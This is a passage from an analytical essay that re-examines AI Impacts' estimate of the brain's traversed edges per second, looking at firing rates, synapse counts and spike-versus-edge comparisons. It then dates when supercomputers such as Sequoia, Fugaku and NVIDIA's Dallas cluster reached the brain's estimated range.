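Recordings from individual neurons usually show much faster firing. AI Impacts cites averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 in awake macaques. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites rodent studies with averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second.

Part of the reason is how researchers find the neurons. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) explains that for decades an experimenter would slowly push a metal electrode through the cortex until it picked up spikes. An experimenter working this way can easily miss a neuron that fires once a minute. Fast-firing cells must be uncommon, because the experimenter had to search even though hundreds of neurons lie within the electrode's range at any moment.

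AI Impacts corrected for this by dividing such rates by ten, because one analysis suggested that at least 90% of neurons are practically silent. That reduces 3 to 18 spikes per second to 0.3 to 1.8, in line with the energy budget. That 90% figure now looks far too high. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded from awake rats with glass electrodes attached to single cells, a method that can find a neuron whether or not it fires. Levenstein and Okun report that most of the neurons in that study fired slowly, but that recordings of this kind haven't found large numbers of silent cells. In one study, only 14 of 106 neurons (13%) fired less than once in 100 seconds.

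So a blanket division by ten has little support, but metal electrodes still overstate the average because they also miss cells that fire slowly. Imaging, which shows all the cells in view, also suggests that electrodes overstate activity. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* found that in awake macaques, about 0.5% of neurons responded to a given picture at half their maximum strength or more, considerably fewer than electrode studies had predicted.

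*MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* pooled 1,854 recordings from people with implanted electrodes who were navigating a virtual environment. The median firing rate was 2.0 spikes per second. In the hippocampus, the median was 1.6 and the middle half of the recordings lay between 0.6 and 4.7. A few very active neurons pull the average well above the median. If the hippocampal rates follow the log-normal curve that the study describes, their average is about 5 spikes per second.

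An average of 5 spikes per second across the whole neocortex would take more energy than the brain has, even on Lennie's favourable assumptions. A true average of 2 would mean that the electrodes missed about three in five neurons, all of them practically silent. Some recordings also combine spikes from several neurons, which inflates the rates. The energy budget is the better basis for estimating the average over the whole cortex because it covers every cell, but the recordings are a reason not to rule out the upper part of AI Impacts' range.

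### Multiplying two averages

The formula uses the average firing rate of neurons, although the correct figure would be the average rate at which spikes reach synapses. AI Impacts noted that the two can differ if neurons that fire often have more or fewer synapses than those that fire rarely, and assumed that the difference is small.

AI Impacts' formula multiplies the number of synapses by the average neuron's firing rate, which gives too low a figure when neurons with more synapses fire more often. For example, if nine neurons each have 1,000 outgoing synapses and fire 0.5 times a second, and a tenth has 9,000 and fires five times a second, the ten neurons have 18,000 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.95 times a second. The formula therefore gives 17,100 synapse-spikes per second. The true number is 4,500 from the first nine neurons plus 45,000 from the tenth, or 49,500, so the formula's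 result is too low by a factor of 2.9.

If the nine small neurons instead fire five times a second and the large one 0.5 times, the true total is still 49,500. But the average rate rises to 4.55, and the formula gives 81,900, which is too high.

In general,

true total / product of averages = 1 + r × a × b

where r is the correlation between a neuron's number of outgoing synapses and its firing rate, and a and b are the standard deviations of these two quantities, each divided by its own average. Firing rates vary so much that even a weak correlation matters. The hippocampal recordings imply a b of about 3. If a is 1, a correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the total.

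Nobody seems to have measured this correlation across the human brain. *Balanced Active Core in Heterogeneous Neuronal Networks* describes a model in which uneven connections produce a small core of very active neurons, similar to what researchers have seen in the cortex. This makes a link between connections and activity plausible, but incoming connections make a neuron fire, while the TEPS estimate depends on outgoing ones.

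The problem is much smaller for a rate that comes from an energy budget, because a spike from a neuron with many synapses uses more energy and so counts for more. If each spike in the first example uses one unit of energy per synapse, the ten neurons use 49,500 units a second. Dividing this total by 1,800 units, the average energy per spike across the neurons, gives 27.5 spikes a second, or 2.75 per neuron. That is not the true average rate per neuron, but multiplying it by the 18,000 synapses gives exactly 49,500, the correct number of synapses traversed per second. In Lennie's budget, only about half the energy used by a spike depends directly on the number of synapses, so the correction is incomplete. Rates measured with electrodes would not be corrected at all.

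The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is an extreme case of the same problem. The neocortex has only 15 to 25% of the neurons in a mammal's brain, and most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only a handful of synapses each. According to *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, these cells fire very rarely in awake mice at rest but can fire much faster when the animals run. If they all stopped firing, the average rate over the brain's neurons could drop to about a fifth of the rate in the neocortex, yet the number of synapse-spikes would hardly change.

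AI Impacts largely avoided this error, perhaps by accident, because its formula for the whole brain weights regions by volume, not by number of neurons. The cerebellum has few synapses for its number of cells. Its largest neurons, the Purkinje cells, have up to 200,000 synapses each, but humans have only some tens of millions of these cells. Together they have at most several trillion synapses, compared with 140 trillion in the neocortex. The upper estimate of 320 trillion for the whole brain implies 180 trillion outside the neocortex, and the cerebellum probably doesn't contain many of those.

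### Spikes that arrive and transmit nothing

A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect, because the synapse releases its transmitter only some of the time. Carlsmith quotes a textbook range for the probability of release at a single site, from less than 0.1 to more than 0.9. Lennie assumed 0.5, but cited measurements in the neocortex, at or near body temperature, in which synapses failed less than 20% of the time when spikes were infrequent. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* used energy consumption to calculate an average of 0.45 for the visual cortex of rats, whereas the earlier budget for rats had assumed 0.25. Human synapses may be at the reliable end of the range. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review, describes large release sites and transmitter stores, which are consistent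 with high reliability.

AI Impacts describes a synapse as traversed when it transmits a signal, but its formula counts every spike that arrives. If each spike has a 0.5 probability of triggering neurotransmitter release, counting only successful transmissions halves the estimate to between 9 and 320 trillion traversed edges per second.

The firing rate and the release probability are linked. Each spike uses less energy when synapses are less reliable, so neurons can fire more often on the same energy. In Lennie's energy budget, a release probability of 0.8 allows 0.12 spikes per second, and a probability of 0.2 allows 0.24. Multiplying each firing rate by its release probability gives 0.096 and 0.048 transmissions per synapse per second, so a fourfold change in the probability changes the number of transmissions only twofold.

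### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others near the middle of AI Impacts' ranges, at 240 trillion synapses and 0.45 spikes per second, which give 108 trillion TEPS. The density row scales from the neocortex to the whole brain by a factor of 1.7. The correlation row uses the spreads given above.

| Input | Low value | High value | Result (trillion TEPS) | High result / low result |
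|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate, per second | 0.1 | 2 | 24 to 480 | 20 |
| Share of arriving spikes that transmit | 20% | 80% | 22 to 86 | 4 |
| Synapses per cubic micrometre of neocortex | 0.33 | 0.70 | 120 to 250 | 2.1 |
| Correlation between synapses and firing rate | 0 | 0.3 | 108 to 205 | 1.9 |
| Synapses in the brain / synapses in the neocortex | 1.3 | 2.3 | 82 to 145 | 1.8 |

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the firing rate. On AI Impacts' figures, knowing the exact number of synapses would still leave the top of the range 20 times the bottom, while knowing the exact firing rate would reduce that ratio to less than two.

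The inputs in the table are also less independent than they appear. If the neocortex has 140 trillion synapses instead of Lennie's 333 trillion, each spike activates fewer synapses and uses about a third less energy. The average firing rate that the energy budget can support then rises from 0.16 to about 0.24 spikes per second. The neocortex handles 33 trillion synapse-spikes per second instead of 53 trillion, so a 2.4-fold difference in synapses produces a 1.6-fold difference in TEPS. Scaled to the whole brain with AI Impacts' factors of 1.3 and 2.3, Lennie's budget gives roughly 40 to 120 trillion TEPS. This is the lower part of the published range, and reaching the top would require several errors in Lennie's budget, all in the same direction.

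Carlsmith made a similar count as a step towards an estimate in FLOPS. Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 10^13 to 10^15 "spikes through synapses" per second. AI Impacts' range lies within this one, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Carlsmith took the firing rate mainly from Lennie and AI Impacts. For the upper limit, Carlsmith allowed for three times as many synapses as AI Impacts but only half the firing rate. Carlsmith also suspected that the highest synapse count and firing rate may not be possible together, because a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron might not have the energy for the higher rates.

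Older estimates are much higher, mostly because they assume faster firing. Carlsmith cites Ralph Merkle, who in 1989 multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16, and Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 assumed about 100 signals a second at each synapse. Carlsmith considers 100 too high, and 10 possible only if Lennie's estimate is off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Carlsmith's list also includes a 2012 estimate that AI Impacts didn't know of. Martins and colleagues added up spikes at synapses across types of neurons and brain regions and got 4.3 × 10^15 per second, nearly seven times the top of AI Impacts' range. Even with 320 trillion synapses, this requires an average of about 13 spikes per second at each synapse. By Lennie's calculation, a neocortex that fired at that rate would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

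## Whether the two counts measure the same thing

Programs that simulate brains treat them as graphs. NEST, a widely used simulator, represents neurons as nodes and synapses as directed edges, and *Constructing Neuronal Network Models in Massively Parallel Environments* describes graphs of about 10^9 nodes and 10^13 edges. A computer running such a model has to deliver every spike to every synapse it would reach in the brain. AI Impacts therefore considered its brain figure important partly as a lower bound on the number of edges per second a computer must traverse to simulate a brain's connections and firing.

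One way to test the comparison is to check whether delivering a spike to a synapse takes a computer as much work as traversing an edge in Graph500. If it takes more, a machine that only just matches the brain's TEPS figure is too slow to simulate the brain, and if it takes less, the machine has capacity to spare. AI Impacts named four assumptions behind the comparison: that the communication that matters is between neurons, that a spike is similar to an edge traversal, that the pattern of traffic makes little difference, and that the two graphs are alike in the relevant ways.

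### Signals that the count leaves out

Counting synapse-spikes leaves out activity inside neurons and any signal that doesn't use an ordinary chemical synapse. AI Impacts defended this by stating its view that long-distance communication takes place between neurons. It also estimated from Lennie's figures that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication.

The largest omission is probably the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its input. They can produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites recordings by Moore and colleagues in which dendrites fired five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration.

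Even high rates of dendritic spiking would add fairly little to the count, because the brain has far fewer neurons than synapses. Suppose each of 10^11 neurons had 100 separate stretches of dendrite, and each stretch fired ten times as often as a cell body that averages 0.45 spikes per second. The resulting 45 trillion dendritic spikes per second would raise the mid-range estimate of 108 trillion synapse-spikes by about 40%. This allowance is generous because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which have only a handful of synapses each.

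Dendritic spikes also stay within one cell, so a computer can simulate them on the processor that holds the neuron, which adds arithmetic and local memory use but no traffic between processors. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) similarly contrasts models that divide each neuron into many compartments, which require the computer to solve a large number of equations, with models that treat each neuron as a single point, where the main bottleneck is sending spikes between the nodes of the cluster.

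If dendrites matter a great deal, TEPS may be the wrong unit. Carlsmith discusses a study by Beniaguev and colleagues that needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOPS, roughly a thousand times LineShine's Linpack score. The computer's speed at arithmetic would then be the limit, however fast it could pass messages. Carlsmith didn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might work as well.

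Gap junctions are harder to dismiss. They are direct electrical connections that let ions flow between cells in either direction within a fraction of a millisecond, without a spike. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith suggested to Carlsmith that a model could update each one at every time step. Millisecond steps would mean 1,000 updates a second, whereas a chemical synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second on AI Impacts' figures. Each gap junction would therefore count as 500 to 10,000 chemical synapses. If there were one for every thousand chemical synapses, gap junctions would add between half and ten times the count based on chemical synapses alone.

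Carlsmith reports only that gap junctions seem to be much less common than chemical synapses, so omitting them could make the count slightly or seriously too low. But gap junctions join cells that touch, so a computer could again keep most of their traffic on one processor.

Chemicals that diffuse between cells add much less. Neurons release some of these, called neuropeptides, only after several hundred spikes. For one neuropeptide, oxytocin, Carlsmith cites a rate of one packet per cell every few seconds. If every neuron released a packet every three seconds and each packet affected 100 cells, that would add 3.3 trillion signals a second, less than a fifth of the low end of the range for the brain. Neurons also influence one another through electric fields, but these shift a cell's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and it takes about 15 millivolts to trigger a spike.

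Leaving out these signals makes the brain's figure too low, but probably by less than a factor of two unless gap junctions are common and also need constant updating. The omission is reasonable for communication between distant parts of the brain, and long-distance communication is what strains a large computer.

### At the end of an edge

An ordinary outward search checks whether the vertex at the end of each edge already has a parent, and records one if not. When another processor holds that vertex, the check requires a message. According to *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (Buluç, Beamer and colleagues, 2017), the message contains the numbers that identify the two vertices the edge joins.

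A simulated spike requires different work. When it reaches the synapse after a delay, the computer reads the synapse's strength and adds a corresponding amount to the receiving neuron's input. If the model includes learning, the computer may also change the strength, depending on how closely the two neurons' spikes follow each other.

| | Edge in an outward search | Spike at a simulated synapse |
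|---|---|---|
| Data read | The neighbour's number and whether it has a parent | The receiving neuron's number, the strength and the delay |
| Data written | A parent, if the neighbour is new | Input to the neuron every time, and sometimes a new strength |
| Timing | As soon as possible | At a set moment |
| Arithmetic | Practically none | 1 to 100 operations, and up to 100 more for learning |

The arithmetic in the right-hand column comes from Carlsmith, whose ranges allow for a good deal of biological detail.

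AI Impacts considered whether a spike might carry more information than an edge traversal. One author expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two, but had not investigated it. The author argued that precise timing adds little information, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit.

That part of the argument is right. If a neuron fires about once a second and its timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike can fall in any of 1,000 milliseconds, so specifying when it occurs takes about 10 bits. Carlsmith quotes the same rough figure from the researcher Paul Christiano. Timing ten times as precise would require only about 13 bits.

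Nobody has defined how much information an edge traversal carries. A message containing two 64-bit vertex numbers has 128 bits, while picking out one vertex among 2.2 trillion takes 41. Checking whether the vertex is new yields only about 0.2 bits, because a vertex has 32 links on average and only one of them supplies its parent, so the vertex has nearly always been visited already. A spike's 10 bits could therefore be anywhere from a thirteenth of what a traversal carries to fifty times as much.

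A more useful comparison is between the messages a computer has to send to simulate spikes and to traverse edges. In the brain, an axon leads to the right cells, so a spike needs no address, but a computer has to supply one. In *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019), each spike message consists of the neuron's identity and the time of the spike. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits and the time takes 10, for a total of 47. A message with two vertex numbers needs at least 82 bits at scale 41, about 1.7 times as many. The guess is therefore reasonably close, though mainly because the numbers identifying neurons or vertices take up most of both messages.

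The difference in memory is also about a factor of two, in the other direction. In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) allow two 64-bit numbers per synapse, or 1.6 petabytes for the 10^14 synapses of the human cortex. A search program needs one such number for each entry in an adjacency list. The simulator also writes data for every spike, while the search writes only when it finds a new vertex. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a real synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so a more compact format might narrow the memory gap.

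A more important difference between the two counts is that a graph search can skip edges. It can stop reading a vertex's list of neighbors as soon as it finds that vertex's parent, but a neuron's response depends on all its inputs, so a simulator has to process every spike. If a machine reaches its Graph500 score by skipping nine edges in ten, it could deliver spikes at perhaps a tenth of that rate, even if delivering a spike took no more work than checking an edge.

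### One message for many synapses

Simulators store the data for each synapse on the processor that holds the receiving neuron. When a neuron fires, its processor only has to send one message to each processor that holds any of its targets. So when a neuron with 10,000 synapses fires, the count of synapse-spikes rises by 10,000, but the computer can send fewer messages than that. Golosio and colleagues give each receiving processor a stand-in for the distant neuron, with a list of its targets on that processor. When the message arrives, the stand-in "fires" and the processor delivers the spike to every target on the list.

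Suppose a neuron has six targets, with one on its own processor, three on a second and two on a third. One spike causes six synapse-spikes but only two messages, one to each of the other processors.

The saving depends on how many processors share the network. Jordan and colleagues worked out how likely a neuron is to have targets on a given processor if it has 10,000 targets placed at random. With M processors, the same reasoning gives the average number that hold at least one target:

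M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^10,000]

| Processors | Processors that hold a target | Synapses per message |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 313 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6,300 | 1.6 |
| 158,976 (the nodes in Fugaku's 2020 run) | 9,700 | 1.03 |

On 1,000 processors, the number of synapse-spikes is ten times the number of messages. On a machine with as many nodes as Fugaku, the two numbers are almost equal, because nearly every target is on a different node. The work in memory is the same in both cases, since a processor still has to handle each synapse separately once the message arrives.

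Software also has to take the number of processors into account. Earlier versions of NEST sent every spike to every processor, which then checked whether it held any of that spike's targets. This worked well on small machines, but Jordan and colleagues point out that beyond about 10,000 processors, most spikes arrive at processors where they have no targets, and the time spent on useless checks grows with the network. Their version sends each spike only to the processors that hold its targets.

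Graph searches have a similar shortcut, so the brain's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. *Scalable Breadth-First Search on a GPU Cluster* (Pan, Pearce and Owens, 2018) describes a program that separates the vertices with many links from the rest. The processors combine their information about the well-connected vertices in one collective operation and send individual messages only for the others. The program reached 260 GTEPS on 124 graphics chips. A Graph500 score from such a program already includes some of the benefit of serving many edges with one message.

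Treating a synapse-spike as an edge traversal therefore overstates the traffic between processors, by a factor of ten or more on small clusters but hardly at all on very large ones with random wiring. It also understates the work within each processor, by a factor of about two for plain memory access and up to another factor of ten if the score depends on skipped edges.

### Busy connections and quiet ones

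AI Impacts presumed that brains and graph searches spread their traffic over the edges quite differently, but assumed that this makes little difference to the number of edges a computer can traverse. It thought this assumption could fail if the brain used its short connections more than its long ones, but knew of no particular reason to expect that.

The uneven use of neurons is better documented. An ordinary search examines each edge once from each end, whereas the brain uses some connections hundreds of times as often as others. On the log-normal curve that describes the hippocampal recordings mentioned earlier, the most active tenth of neurons produces about 60% of all spikes, and the least active half about 6%.

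This does little to help a computer. Data that it uses often can stay in fast memory on the chip, but the brain is too large for that to work well. A neuron that fires ten times a second spikes about every 100 milliseconds. In that time, at 108 trillion synapse-spikes per second, the whole network produces about 11 trillion synapse-spikes. Each of 1,000 computers would have to handle 11 billion of them, reading some 170 gigabytes of synapse data. A processor's cache typically holds megabytes, so it would have discarded the first neuron's data long before that neuron's next spike.

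Uneven activity can also leave processors idle. If one processor holds a particularly active group of neurons, the others have to wait for it at the end of each step. To avoid this, NEST assigns neurons to processors in turn, one at a time, so that members of an active group end up on different processors. Golosio and colleagues note that this method is best suited to networks with uniform structure and activity, and that it does not use the brain's spatial organisation.

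A larger difference is when messages must be sent. A Graph500 search does most of its work in two or three enormous steps, so processors can send messages in large batches. *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* describes spikes in the brain as "irregular, asynchronous, sparse, and delayed". Few neurons fire at any one moment, and a simulator has to deliver their spikes before it can continue.

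A rough calculation shows that the batches in a brain simulation can be very small. Fugaku's 158,976 nodes form about 25 billion pairs of sender and receiver. If the wiring were random and the simulation ran as fast as a real brain, nearly all of the 108 trillion synapse-spikes per second would need separate entries in messages. Each pair would exchange about 4,300 entries a second, or about four in each one-millisecond step. By contrast, in a search of 35 trillion edges, each pair would have about 1,400 edges to report, nearly all of them within a few steps.

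Small batches waste network capacity. With the Blue Gene/Q packets described earlier, each entry takes 72 bytes when sent alone, 18 in a batch of four, and about 7 in a batch of 40. A simulation with one-millisecond steps would therefore use more than twice as much capacity per entry as a search with full packets. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it would use about ten times as much as the search. The delay before a spike takes effect can give a simulator time to collect larger batches, so these figures are closer to the worst case.

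The simulator also has to determine which processors have spikes to send. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (2018) describes a program in which each process first sends a count of its spikes to every process that might need them, even if the count is zero. It then opens a connection only to those for which it has spikes. This prevents empty deliveries but adds a round of messages to every step.

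Assuming that the pattern of traffic doesn't matter makes the largest computers look roughly two to ten times better than they are. The error is much smaller on a cluster with fewer, more powerful nodes. With 1,000 nodes, each pair would have about 40,000 entries to exchange every millisecond, enough to fill many packets.

### Fewer nodes, more links

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, while the largest Graph500 graphs have 2.2 × 10^12 vertices. But a vertex has 32 links on average, and a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts thought these differences less important than they seem, because the number of edges and how often signals cross them matter most.

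The average of 32 links per vertex exaggerates the contrast somewhat. At scale 41, about seven in ten vertices have no links, so a search never reaches them. The rest average roughly 107 links. A typical neuron therefore has 34 to 60 times as many links as the average linked vertex, compared with 110 to 200 times as many when all vertices are counted.

Connections are also distributed much less evenly in the benchmark's graph than in the brain. At scale 41, the benchmark's best-connected vertex has around 900 million links, millions of times the average. The brain's Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 synapses, only about 30 to 60 times as many as the average neuron. A search program has to keep a few huge vertices from overloading the processors that hold them, a problem that a brain simulator doesn't have.

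To compare graphs with different numbers of nodes, AI Impacts argued that a computer can treat ten connected nodes with ten links each as one node with around ninety links. The maximum is actually 82, because the ten nodes have 100 link ends between them, and joining them into a group takes at least nine links, which use up 18 ends. If every node in the group is linked to every other, the 45 internal links use up 90 ends and leave only ten for connections to the outside. The argument therefore works only if the nodes in a group have few links among themselves.

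Applying the rule to Graph500 reverses one of AI Impacts' comparisons. A loosely joined group of n vertices with 32 links each has

32n − 2(n − 1) = 30n + 2

links to the outside. It takes 120 vertices to match a neuron with 3,600 links, and 213 to match one with 6,400. A brain of 10^11 neurons is thus equivalent to a graph of 12 to 21 trillion vertices. AI Impacts described the brain as about twenty times smaller than the largest benchmark graph, which is true of the number of nodes. By its own rule, however, the brain is five to ten times larger. The number of edges gives nearly the same answer, with 180 to 320 trillion synapses against 35 trillion edges.

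The conversion adds little traffic. If 120 vertices stand for one neuron, each spike crosses 119 links inside the group in addition to the neuron's 1,800 outgoing synapses, an increase of less than 7%. But this holds only if the whole group is on one processor, and Graph500's random renumbering would scatter the group across the machine.

### Whether size and degree change the cost of an edge

According to AI Impacts, doubling the number of edges should double the time a breadth-first search takes, however many edges each vertex has. In theory this is nearly right. Buluç and colleagues give the time for an ordinary search as proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of edges. The vertices add about 6% to that total when there are 16 edges per vertex, and less than 0.1% when there are 1,800.

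The number of edges per vertex matters much more when the search takes the shortcut of starting from unvisited vertices and looking for their parents. The amount of data exchanged between processors then depends mainly on the number of vertices, not edges. Buluç and colleagues derive a formula for the saving. With 16 edges per vertex, four steps of this kind and a 128-by-128 grid of processors, the shortcut reduces the data sent by a factor of about 11. With 1,800 edges per vertex, the factor would be about 400.

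A computer might therefore get a much higher TEPS score on the brain's wiring diagram than on a Graph500 graph. That wouldn't mean it could simulate the brain faster, because the gain would come from edges the search never examined. In this respect, making the Graph500 graph more like the brain's wiring diagram would make the score a worse guide to how fast a computer could deliver spikes.

AI Impacts expected the computation needed for a search to grow in proportion to edges × log(edges), because a larger graph needs longer numbers to identify its edges. The largest benchmark graph has 2^45 edges, and the brain has between 2^47 and 2^48 synapses. By this formula, each edge in the brain would need about 5 to 7% more computation than an edge in that graph, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

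The measurements described earlier suggest that size can reduce speed far more than the formula predicts. When the graph and the machine both grew 16-fold, Fugaku's nodes would have kept about 91% of their speed under the formula, but they lost more than half of it. For the Blue Gene/Q run with more vertices on each node, the formula predicts a loss of less than a fifth, but the speed per node was only about a fortieth of the best.

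Traversal slows abruptly when the data no longer fits in one kind of memory, or when more of it has to cross the network. This is a bigger problem than the length of the numbers, since Buluç and colleagues use 64 bits for every vertex regardless of the size of the graph. No smooth formula captures these sudden slowdowns, and a brain-sized graph could trigger one even though the benchmark graph does not.

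### Why local wiring should help

AI Impacts suggested that random graphs are a particularly difficult case and that the brain should be somewhat easier if more of its connections are local. Buluç and colleagues note that Graph500's graphs lack good separators, so they cannot be cut into large pieces with few links between the pieces. *Optimizing Communication by Compression for Multi-GPU Scalable Breadth-First Searches* (2017) describes the low locality of large graphs as a major problem in graph computing, because entries that belong together are often far apart in memory.

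When a graph is spread at random over 1,000 processors, 99.9% of its edges run from one processor to another. According to Jordan and colleagues, a neuron in the cortex receives about half its connections from cells nearby, and about 100,000 neurons lie under a square millimetre of cortex. If the 12 to 16 billion neurons of the human neocortex were divided evenly among Fugaku's nodes, each node would hold 75,000 to 100,000, or roughly a square millimetre's worth. A node that held a real patch of cortex instead of a random selection of neurons could deliver many of its spikes without using the network. The saving would be at most about half, because cells near the edge of a patch have neighbours on other nodes.

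The number of messages could fall much further if a neuron's distant targets are close to one another. Suppose 5,000 of a neuron's 10,000 synapses are on its own node and the other 5,000 are on 50 distant nodes. Each spike would then need 50 messages, compared with about 9,700 under random wiring. If each distant synapse were on a different node, the spike would need 5,000 messages, still about half as many as under random wiring.

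Golosio and colleagues used such grouping in a simulation of the macaque's visual cortex. They simulated 32 areas, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre, and put each area on its own graphics chip. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, or about 5,900 synapses per neuron. A spike never needs more than 31 messages, because there are only 31 other chips. However, the model is far smaller than a brain, and any placement on 32 chips would have kept the number of messages low. Placing the neurons by area also keeps each area's internal connections on one chip.

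Exploiting locality makes it harder to divide the work evenly. Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same processor reduces the number of messages, but can leave one processor with many active neurons. Distributing neurons one by one balances the load, but places neighbours on different processors, so their local connections become distant ones. Jordan and colleagues add that the long-distance half of the connections distinguishes brains from most physical systems, such as a bridge or a flowing liquid, in which each part affects only its immediate surroundings. These long-distance connections also make it difficult to move neurons between processors during a simulation.

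Jordan and colleagues call the random network on which they tested their program a "worst-case scenario" for this reason, and it resembles a Graph500 graph more than it resembles a brain. Assuming that the brain's graph is like a Graph500 graph therefore makes computers look worse than they are as far as wiring is concerned, by up to a factor of two in connections that cross the network and possibly by much more in messages. The brain's larger number of edges has the opposite effect, because a computer may have to use slower memory or more nodes to hold them.

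## When supercomputers reached the brain's range, and at what cost

Whether a supercomputer has matched the brain in TEPS depends on what counts as a match. AI Impacts estimates the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, so the threshold could be the low end, the high end, or the geometric mean of about 107 trillion. A computer can pass any of these thresholds on a graph much smaller than the brain's. A stricter test requires a speed within the range on a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses.

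| Mark | First or closest score | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Low end: 18 trillion TEPS | Passed by Sequoia, with 23.8 trillion | November 2014 |
| Middle: 107 trillion TEPS | Passed by Fugaku, with 137.1 trillion | May 2023 |
| High end: 640 trillion TEPS | Not reached; the Dallas cluster scored 410 trillion | November 2025 |
| Speed within the range on at least 180 trillion edges | Not reached; Fugaku searched 141 trillion edges | June 2025 |

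The dates for Sequoia and Fugaku are the latest possible dates for when supercomputers reached the brain's range, because owners can report a machine's speed years after it was fast enough, or never report it.

### Sequoia and the low end

AI Impacts used the November 2014 list, on which Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ranked first with 23,751 GTEPS, about a third above the low end of the brain's estimated range. AI Impacts concluded that if communication is the main bottleneck for brains and for hardware that replicates them, existing machines could probably perform at the level of a brain, or at least at a thirtieth of it. The page's summary also puts the brain within a factor of ten of existing supercomputers. That is true for the middle of the range, which was 4.5 times Sequoia's score, but not for the high end, which was 27 times its score.

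The K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, also passed the low end of the brain's range. Its 82,944 nodes, at the 377 million TEPS per node mentioned earlier, total about 31 trillion TEPS.

The record had grown about 3,600-fold in the four years up to that point, from 6.6 billion TEPS on the first list in November 2010. Much of this was catching up, as owners of larger machines entered and programmers learned how to search these graphs. From November 2014 to November 2025, the record grew only 17-fold, or about 30% a year. At that pace, it takes almost nine years to grow tenfold.

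Because supercomputers' scores have grown slowly, the dates depend heavily on the brain estimate and on how traversed edges compare with spikes. If a search skips nine edges in ten, the machine running it might deliver spikes at only a tenth of its score. Sequoia would then have delivered 2.4 trillion spikes a second, far below the low end of the brain's range. Fugaku would have been the first to pass that low end, between November 2023, when a tenth of its score was 13.9 trillion, and June 2025, when it was 20.4 trillion. This plausible correction would delay the earliest match by about a decade.

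Without that correction, reaching the low end of the brain's range is no longer unusual. Eight machines on Graph500's June 2025 list scored above 18 trillion TEPS, up from five in November 2023. One of them, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, scored 23.756 trillion, practically the same as Sequoia's score.

### Fugaku and the middle of the range

In November 2020, Fugaku scored 102,956 GTEPS, within 4% of the middle of the brain's estimated range. Average firing rates are too uncertain for a 4% gap to matter, so 2020 is as good a date for reaching the middle as any later one. Graph500 (2023) certified a score of 137,096 GTEPS in May 2023, which put Fugaku clearly past the middle. The score was slightly higher by November, and RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) gives about 204 trillion TEPS (204,000 GTEPS) for June 2025.

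All of these scores come from the same hardware, which had been running for about three years when it passed the middle of the range in 2023, so that date mostly reflects when programmers learned to use it.

Frontier seems to have made an even bigger jump. It scored 29.7 trillion TEPS in June 2025 with a program derived from Fugaku's. According to MEXT, it ranked third in November, one place above the Wuhan machine. Unless Wuhan's score had changed, Frontier must have reached at least 115 trillion, nearly four times its June score. The most likely explanation is a better program, which supports the earlier suspicion that Fugaku's program suited Frontier badly. Frontier is missing from MEXT's top ten for June 2026, although a score that high would still have earned it fourth place.

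The Wuhan machine passed the middle of the brain's range with much less equipment than Fugaku. It entered the Graph500 list in November 2023 with 115,358 GTEPS on 252 nodes, while Fugaku used 152,064 nodes. The two machines' nodes are very different, since Wuhan's contain NVIDIA A100 graphics chips. The core count in its entry implies four chips per node, or about 1,000 in all.

The narrower brain estimate, based on Lennie's energy budget, is 40 to 120 trillion TEPS. Fugaku was near the top of that range by 2020 and above it by 2023. Anyone who trusts the energy budget more than the electrode recordings can reasonably say that supercomputers have overtaken the brain in raw TEPS scores.

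### The Dallas cluster and the high end

NVIDIA's cluster in Dallas, listed as eos-dfw, has eight H100 graphics chips in each node. Its first score, in June 2025, was 127 trillion TEPS, or 31 GTEPS per chip. In November it reached 410 trillion TEPS, which is 64% of the high end of the brain's range. That run used 8,192 chips, an average of 50 GTEPS per chip.

The new record ended Fugaku's run of eleven consecutive first places. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) reports that Fugaku came second.

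In June 2026 the Dallas cluster was still first, LineShine was second and Fugaku was third. If the other two kept their earlier scores, LineShine's must be between 204 and 410 trillion TEPS, past the middle of the brain's range but short of the high end. LineShine is far larger than the Dallas cluster. Dongarra (2026), a supercomputing researcher at the University of Tennessee, writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that it has 22,680 nodes with two processors each and no graphics chips.

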